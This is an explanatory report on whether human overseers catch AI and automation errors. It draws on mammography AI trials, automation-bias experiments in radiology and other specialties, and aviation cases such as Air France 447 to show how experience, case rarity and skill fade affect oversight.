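Some newer systems give a verdict on the whole mammogram instead of marking a spot. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested the wording of such verdicts in four experiments with 152 non-expert readers recruited at a university. Each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated aid was right about two-thirds of the cancers and two-thirds of the normal images.

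| Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message otherwise | Participants | Images reported as cancer | Share of those reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None | 39 | 16.7% | 67.6% |
| "Cancer Likely" | None | 39 | 16.5% | 61.0% |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 38 | 15.5% | 64.6% |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 36 | 16.9% | 61.6% |

People missed the fewest cancers overall with the version in the first row. The four versions did not differ significantly in false alarms or in either of the measures in the last two columns. When the aid gave a verdict on every image, people relied on it more and missed more cancers overall. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this because they expected people to search less thoroughly after an explicit all-clear than after no message.

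The advice about certainty has weaker support. When the aid showed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images and no message on others, people missed more of the cancers it flagged than of those it didn't. Over-reliance would produce the opposite pattern, and the researchers could not explain the result. They recommend clinical testing of a definite message shown only for suspicious images. The stronger lesson for designers may be to avoid showing a reassuring "absent" message on cases that the software handles badly.

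It is uncertain how far these results apply to radiologists. Students who learned about a few cancers an hour earlier have little knowledge to check a prompt against. Kunar and Watson cite a study in which eight radiologists also found fewer abnormalities in areas without a prompt, and another in which experienced readers depended less on prompts than newer ones. Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists follow wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Prompts therefore probably affect radiologists in the same direction, but the error rates should not be read as estimates for a clinic.

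### Minimum reading volumes

An older safeguard is to require each reader to see a minimum number of mammograms. American federal rules require a doctor to interpret at least 960 over two years, an average of 480 a year. The UK's screening programme expects its readers to read at least 5,000 a year.

If all the mammograms come from screening, a reader at the American minimum sees about two cancers a year, compared with 15 to 20 at the British minimum. Many American readers read far more mammograms than the minimum, and some of these are from women with symptoms, who are more likely to have cancer. But a doctor who sees two cancers a year could go several years without seeing one of an unusual type.

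The evidence links higher reading volume more clearly to fewer false positives than to fewer missed cancers. *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (Buist and colleagues, 2011) compared 120 radiologists and found that those who read more mammograms had fewer false positives and similar sensitivity, the share of cancers found. This means they were better at distinguishing cancer from its absence. Practice is a plausible cause, although skilled readers may also choose, or be given, more screening work.

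Requiring radiologists to read a minimum number of mammograms increases the number of cancers they see, but not the proportion of cases with cancer. The fourteen radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment specialised in breast imaging and still missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Minimum-volume rules are therefore a reasonable remedy for a lack of knowledge, but there is little reason to expect them to correct too strict a criterion for judging that a case might be cancer.

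### Trials in which AI sorts mammograms by risk

The largest trial of AI sorting is MASAI, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI group worked:

1. A commercial system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
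2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas, which readers were to turn on only after their own search.
4. Readers were to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group required 44% fewer readings, with no significant rise in recalls. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI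 group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups.

In a Spanish trial, radiologists using AI did not read the low-risk mammograms. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied this strategy and standard double reading in parallel to 31,301 women. Radiologists using the AI strategy read only about a third of the mammograms, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the summary on the French site cancer.fr (2026), workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000.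 Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed.

These are good results for AI sorting as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about sites with little experience, because MASAI's readers were mostly specialists who read many mammograms. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Only those with more than two years of experience could read alone.

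### How sorting changes what each reader expects

Sorting splits mammograms into lists with very different cancer prevalence. In MASAI, the mammograms for single and double reading went into separate worklists. Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes on the analysis of the first 80,000 women, reports 208 cancers among 2,875 women in the high-risk list. This fits the earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score. At most 36 of the AI group's 244 cancers were therefore in the single-reading list, which held 92% of the mammograms. Counting only cancers found at screening, prevalence was about 72 per 1,000 in the high-risk list and 1 per 1,000 in the single-reading list.

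The threshold rule gives an idea of what this could do to a reader. Take one with a d′ of 2 whose criterion on unsorted mammograms is midway between the two curves. If the reader adjusts fully to each list and weighs the two kinds of error as before, the error rates become:

| List | Cancers per 1,000 | Odds against cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 6 | 163 to 1 | 16% | 16% |
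| High risk, double reading | 72 | 13 to 1 | 1% | 61% |
| All others, single reading | 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 46% | 3% |

These figures illustrate why sorting can work well overall and still create a weak spot. They are not predictions, since real radiologists recall only about 2% of women. Across both lists, this reader would miss about 8% of cancers instead of 16% and raise fewer false alarms, because the AI's score is useful evidence. But nearly all the remaining misses would be cancers the AI had scored low.

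The calculation also assumes that the AI and the reader make independent mistakes. If both miss the same faint cancers, the cancers on the single-reading list will be harder to spot as well as rarer. The list also has no second reader, even though double reading can offset the effect of rarity. Kunar cites an experiment in which having two people search independently reduced the usual shift towards answering "absent". If an AI system is poor at detecting one type of cancer, it will send those cases to the single-reading list, where a lone reader least expects them.

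Sorting can be even more selective. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes an American study of two AI systems that could pick out mammograms for same-day assessment. Cancer would be about 25 times as common among the flagged mammograms as in screening overall, and about half as common among the rest.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect on readers

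The closest measurement, on the high-risk side, comes from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, without being told the proportion. They followed normal practice, with two readers for each mammogram and a discussion of doubtful cases, and repeated the process at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system.

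| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the first change to the radiologists becoming readier to recall as they gradually realised that cancers were common. This is probably part of the reason, but the original screening was by different radiologists, who could see earlier mammograms and biopsy histories that the study withheld. By the standard formulas, d′ was 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the study without AI. Greater readiness to recall would not by itself lower d′, so the missing information may account for many of the extra false alarms.

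The AI then moved the readers part of the way back. Its threshold was matched to the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, which made it strict for a list full of cancers. When the radiologists used it, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. They changed their minds most often where the signs were subtle. A threshold that suits the whole screening population may therefore be wrong for people who read only the high-risk list.

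Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the opposite shift, towards more misses, among radiologists who read low-risk lists, but they did not test this. Simulations cannot settle the matter either. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled one sorting scheme that would save 44% of the work and miss one cancer that routine reading had found. Such modelling reuses decisions that people made on unsorted mammograms and assumes they would decide the same way on sorted ones. AJMC's *AI assisted mammogram readings reduce radiologist workload maintain performance* notes the same limitation in another study of AI reading.

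The trials tested real readers on sorted lists but did not isolate the effect of the sorting. In the Spanish trial, the extra recalls could reflect readers who expected more cancer, the AI's prompts, or both. In MASAI, overall sensitivity rose, so any loss on the single-reading list was smaller than the gains elsewhere, but sensitivity to particular cancers could still have fallen. Lång and colleagues state that the AI never analysed the mammograms in the comparison group, so the published results cannot show how often radiologists find low-scoring cancers when they do not know the score. Running the same software on those stored images would allow that comparison, but it would not separate the effect of lower expectations from that of losing the second reader.

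## Experiments that give doctors wrong AI advice

The breast-screening trials show how whole programmes perform with AI. They provide less evidence about what readers do when the software is wrong, because nobody controlled when that would happen. Other researchers have selected cases where they knew the AI's advice was wrong, or planted errors themselves, and counted how often doctors corrected them. These experiments test the common assumption that an experienced overseer will catch mistakes that a novice would miss. Nearly all of them measured how people respond to an AI system or to something they believed was one.

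### How far experience protected radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps decide what happens next. A simulated AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

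| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience seems to give partial protection, although the very experienced group had only five readers.

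A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would barely notice the difference. If these rates held for a system that was wrong 5% of the time, very experienced readers would rate about 80% of mammograms correctly and inexperienced readers about 77%.

All the readers saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without them. A wrong rating also may not be a missed cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not proof of harm. On the other hand, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time gives people many chances to become suspicious, and they might check a more reliable system less.

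Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which can lead to needless tests. Suggestions that are too low are more dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers, and knowing what a cancer looks like helps little if a reader has stopped searching for one.

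### False alarms about brain aneurysms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a commercial AI product for detecting cerebral aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The radiologists looked at the software's marks before the original images and rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

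| Readers (three per group) | False marks rated "certainly not present", without AI → with AI | Aneurysms found | Scans without an aneurysm correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

The false alarms had no visible effect on the very experienced group. Inexperienced readers became much less sure that these arteries were healthy, and recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks instead of 9. They also benefited most from the software, which helped them find every aneurysm.

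Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how rare aneurysms are. About 2% of people have one. If the inexperienced readers' figures held in ordinary practice, the software would do more good than harm only if a missed aneurysm was at least 24 times as harmful as a false alarm:

(0.98 × 0.15) / (0.02 × 0.31) ≈ 24

The real ratio is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many scans with false marks. The fall in correctly cleared scans was also small enough to be due to chance.

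Some doctors might act on a false alarm without believing it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. More knowledge would not change that decision, but a rule protecting doctors who overrule the software might.

Many readers also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The experiment did not test whether they were right, because the researchers selected scans for false alarms, not misses. The very experienced group's steady performance therefore does not show that they would find an aneurysm the software had left unmarked.

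### Help and harm in the same readers

AI often helps inexperienced doctors most because they make the most errors. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors to diagnose 100 eardrum images. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images with advice from a working AI system that was right on 95 of them.

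| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI advice accepted when it differed from the first diagnosis | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 48 | 15 |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 155 | 11 |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 181 | 20 |

The doctors corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. The AI probably caused few of the new ones. In 33 of the 46 cases, it agreed with the doctor's original, correct diagnosis, so the doctor more likely changed the diagnosis through ordinary inconsistency over three months. Wrong advice could explain at most the other 13. Because all the doctors worked without AI first, some of the improvement could also come from learning between the two sessions.

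The five images that the AI got wrong are a better test of oversight. The study's counts imply that professors diagnosed them correctly in 11 of 15 readings, senior residents in 14 to 17 of 25, and junior residents in only 8 to 10 of 25. Five images are too few for a firm estimate, but the pattern resembles the one in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

The professors also resisted good advice. With AI they were less accurate than the senior residents, and they were right only 11 of the 26 times they rejected the system's advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found similar resistance. An AI system correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve, but cardiologists, particularly the most experienced, made little change to how they reported the condition. A hospital that chooses overseers for their independence may therefore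 lose some of the benefit of an accurate system.

In other experiments, too, the same people did better on some cases with AI and worse on others. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors classified deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. With a language model's help, junior doctors made their most common error in 21 cases instead of 88. However, 33 of their 800 readings were correct without AI and wrong with it, mostly where the categories were hard to tell apart.

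*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives the cost of wrong advice separately. Correct AI feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points overall and 13.0 points among students. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. From these figures it is possible to calculate how often an AI can be wrong before it does more harm than good:

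break-even error rate = gain when right / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

For the students this is 13.0 / 22.6, or 58%. Few hospitals would buy a system that is wrong more than half the time, but a system with a good overall record could be wrong that often on one unusual type of case. Inexperienced overseers would then do better on average with the system than without it, but worse on that type of case.

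### Larger studies of expertise

The experiments by Dratsch, Kim and Yi and their colleagues involved 27, 9 and 13 doctors respectively. Results from larger studies are less consistent. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirty-four of them examined expertise, and eleven looked at whether experts follow AI advice more or less than others. Four found that experts follow it less, and seven found no clear relationship.

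This does not show that experts and novices are equally easy to mislead, because most of these studies measured agreement with all of the AI's advice, right and wrong together. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. An expert who accepts 92% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice agrees with it 87.8% of the time. A novice who accepts 88% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice agrees with it 87.2% of the time. They agree with the AI almost equally often, but the expert rejects half of the wrong advice and the novice rejects a fifth.

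The relevant measure for oversight is how people respond to wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies reporting that experts followed incorrect advice less than non-experts did. One of them, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases and received wrong advice on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

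| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right diagnosis in both cases | 28% | 17% |
| Average share diagnosed correctly despite wrong advice | 50% | 38% |

The last row follows from the first two. Knowledge of the task helped, but by only 12 percentage points. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label on the advice did not significantly affect the diagnoses. Asking overseers whether they distrust AI is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will overrule it.

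Gaube and colleagues describe some doctors as susceptible to wrong advice and others as critical of it, but they classified each doctor on only two cases, so luck could produce most of this division. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. In the study, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. The researchers found no personal characteristics that predicted susceptibility. An employer who wanted to identify reliable overseers would need to test each person on many more AI errors.

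### Heart sounds and a failing AI

If experience gives only partial protection, a change in procedure might help. A common proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were medical students in their final year. The experiment worked as follows:

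1. Participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it.
2. They listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, in four blocks of ten, and classified each as normal or abnormal.
3. Half of them saw the AI's answer before the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.
4. Without telling anyone, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

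Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent the fall. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it is not strong evidence that judging first does harm. The results do count against treating it as a dependable safeguard.

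The judge-first group's first answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks. These participants had the knowledge to resist the AI but replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported one when asked directly about changes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also reports that physicians find it hard to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI.

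Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers had dropped by the third block, but trust in the AI did not drop clearly until the fourth. In the last block only, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, but the mismatch may have confused the doctors instead of alerting them.

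Giving way to the AI was reasonable given what the participants had been told. Take a doctor who is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the AI is right are

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1

The doctor should then defer to the AI, whether or not they wrote down an answer first. But if the AI's accuracy has actually fallen to 50%, the odds are 3 to 1 that the doctor is right. Judging first gives people an independent answer, but they also need current information about the AI's reliability to know which answer to prefer.

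### When judging first helps

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice has worked better in other studies. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Kunar's delayed prompts also reduced missed cancers when the prompt marked the wrong place.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on the kind of task they do every day. They looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI system that their employer was considering. Radiologists who gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often than those who saw the advice first, whether the AI was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their initial answer.

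This is almost the opposite of the heart-sound result. One likely reason is a difference in confidence. The veterinary radiologists knew their task well, whereas the heart-sound participants came from many specialties, rated their listening skills as average and mostly had no experience with digital recordings. Rosbach and colleagues' results also suggest that pathologists who were surer of their own estimates deferred less to the AI. So judging first may protect people who trust their own answer enough to keep it. Overseers who seldom see the case type are less likely to have that confidence, so the procedure may protect them least.

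Sticking to a first answer also has drawbacks. The AI in Fogliato and colleagues' study was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it meant rejecting some correct advice. Radiologists who had judged first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For a rare case, that could remove the most useful safeguard, escalation to someone who knows the condition. A hospital that asks doctors to judge first could avoid this by automatically sending serious disagreements to a specialist.

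The order in which a clinician and a conversational AI give their analyses can also affect the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

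When clinicians gave their initial diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of them in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The answers clinicians entered seem to have influenced the AI. If so, its agreement was weaker evidence that they were right and could falsely reassure a clinician who was mistaken. A second opinion meant to be independent should come from a system that has not seen the clinician's diagnoses.

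Having doctors record their answers before they see the AI's may be more useful for monitoring the system than for protecting each decision, because the hospital can then track how often doctors and the AI agree. For a doctor who is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, agreement would be 70% when the AI is 90% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate and 25% when it is always wrong. The records would show this fall in agreement even if no individual doctor noticed it. For rare case types, small hospitals would again have to pool their records.

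### Years in the job and exposure to the case type

These experiments mostly compare people by seniority. Jackson and colleagues report that studies usually define experts by years of experience or level of training. Neither measures how many cases of the relevant type someone has handled.

Some results suggest that years of experience alone are a poor guide to how well doctors resist wrong AI advice. Neither work experience nor self-rated listening skill changed the conclusions of the heart-sound experiment, and Everett and colleagues found that years of experience did not affect their results. The three most experienced readers in the aneurysm study showed the clearest resistance to false alarms. They had specialist qualifications in neuroradiology and 4 to 14 years in the field, while the middle group had 5 to 6.5 years in radiology but only 2 to 3 in neuroradiology. The aneurysm study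 therefore comes closer to measuring relevant exposure, although its most experienced readers also had more years in radiology overall.

In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Radiologists often overlook disease in these places, and a doctor has to know this to check them carefully. Such knowledge is specific to a type of case, and a senior doctor may lack it.

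A better test would give the same doctors wrong AI advice on conditions they see every week and on equally difficult conditions they see once a year. If they corrected far fewer errors on the rare conditions, low exposure would be the likely cause, because the doctors' seniority would be the same for both sets of conditions. The researchers would also need to record when each doctor last saw each condition, since a doctor who saw hundreds of cases a decade ago may no longer recognise one.

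## Airline pilots and colonoscopists: skills that automation leaves unpractised

A case type can also become rare because a machine has taken over the work that kept people in practice. Holding an airliner level at 35,000 feet is a basic flying task, but the autopilot does it on ordinary flights. A pilot may therefore go years without doing it by hand, then have to take over without warning when the autopilot disconnects. This lack of practice can affect a whole profession, however many hours its members work.

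Most of the evidence comes from aviation and concerns automation that follows fixed rules, so it applies to AI by analogy. The exception is a Polish study that measured how well doctors found growths in the bowel without AI after AI had become part of their routine.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can weaken the people who are supposed to back it up. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

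1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose their fine timing and judgement. Someone who was once experienced may overcorrect like a beginner.
3. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
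4. They also know less about what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.
5. The machine usually needs help when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than normal, after less practice than normal.

Escalating a case to a more experienced colleague doesn't solve the problem if that colleague has also stopped practising. Bainbridge suspected that the problem was not yet visible in the first automated plants because their operators had learned the work by hand, as later generations would not. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

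The paper is an argument and does not measure how much skill people lose. It also does not imply that automation makes work more dangerous overall. The rate of serious failures is

chance that the machine fails × chance that the operator then fails to cope

Suppose a plant replaces a controller that fails on one day in 100 with one that fails on one day in 10,000. Its operators get out of practice and mishandle half of the failures instead of one in 20. The number of mishandled failures still drops from 5 to 0.5 per 10,000 days, but each failure is ten times as likely to be mishandled. A plant can therefore have an excellent overall record even when its human oversight is very weak.

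*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. It adds that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never develop the skill needed to oversee the agent.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its final report in 2012.

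The captain had gone to rest, leaving one co-pilot flying and the other monitoring. Ice crystals then probably blocked the plane's Pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate airspeed. The calculated speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose.

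| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot took the controls and soon pulled the nose up sharply |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. The plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
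| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hit the sea |

The original fault made the left-hand display show a wrong speed for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. But neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning.

The cockpit made the situation hard to understand. Several messages appeared, but none identified the speed readings as the problem. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the data used to trigger it as invalid. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

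Automation bias may have contributed. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows pilots where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. At one point it showed a nose-up command while the stall warning was sounding. The investigators thought the pilot at the controls was probably trying to follow it.

### What the crew had practised

Neither co-pilot was a beginner, as the monitoring pilot had 6,547 flying hours and the flying pilot had 2,936. Both had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, and their training met the regulations.

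But in the exercise, the pilots knew roughly what was coming, and the simulator showed a simple disagreement between instruments without the stream of messages that appeared during the accident. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

They had even less experience of stalls. They had encountered stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on another Airbus, the A320, in 1998 and 2004. Those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees expected the stall warning. The BEA found that pilots' regular refresher training did not cover stalls. Pilots are unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in their careers, yet the safety planning assumed that they would still recognise one and remember what to do.

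The accident is therefore only partly a case of skills fading. The co-pilots may have forgotten some of what they knew about stalls, but nobody had trained them to fly by hand at high altitude, and they had no chance to learn on the job because the autopilot did that flying. It is also impossible to tell from a single crash how much difference better training would have made. The investigators listed other causes, including the design of the displays and warnings and a breakdown in the pilots' teamwork.

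Crews in the earlier incidents that the BEA studied had reacted similarly. Almost all those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none of those who lost their speed readings in cruise used the emergency manoeuvre for that failure. Because these flights had stayed close to their paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators believed that the existing procedure controlled the risk, and didn't notice that crews weren't using it. An organisation that checks its AI overseers only by counting harmful outcomes could make the same mistake.

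### Which flying skills fade

Some flying skills last longer without practice than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

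Airline pilots fly regularly, but with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots had mostly kept their skill at handling the controls. During the arrival, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and from 5 of 48 when flying by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busiest phase, when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

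The pilots had more serious problems navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this early in their training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Following the correct course on the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum safe altitude | 3 of 16 |
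| Flying the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they failed to check the chart regularly, work out where they were and prepare for the next step.

The experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. Some may never have been good at these tasks. Most were flying into an unfamiliar airport, and none had the advice a co-pilot would normally give. But the pattern matches the 1971 results closely enough to make forgetting a likely explanation.

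Pilots who more often reported thinking about something other than the flight made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by mentally following what the automation is doing, and lose them when they let their minds drift. But some people may concentrate less in general, both in the test and on real flights. The study tested only 16 pilots in a single session, so it cannot separate these explanations.

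Overseeing AI relies mostly on judgement and involves little handling of controls. If judgement fades faster than manual skill in this work, as it does in pilots, overseers will mostly be relying on the skill that fades faster.

### Emergencies that arrive unannounced

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without telling the pilots, after secretly turning off the system that would have warned them.

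| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had difficulty working out what it was and acting in time. In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Air France crew did not do, but only five also increased thrust.

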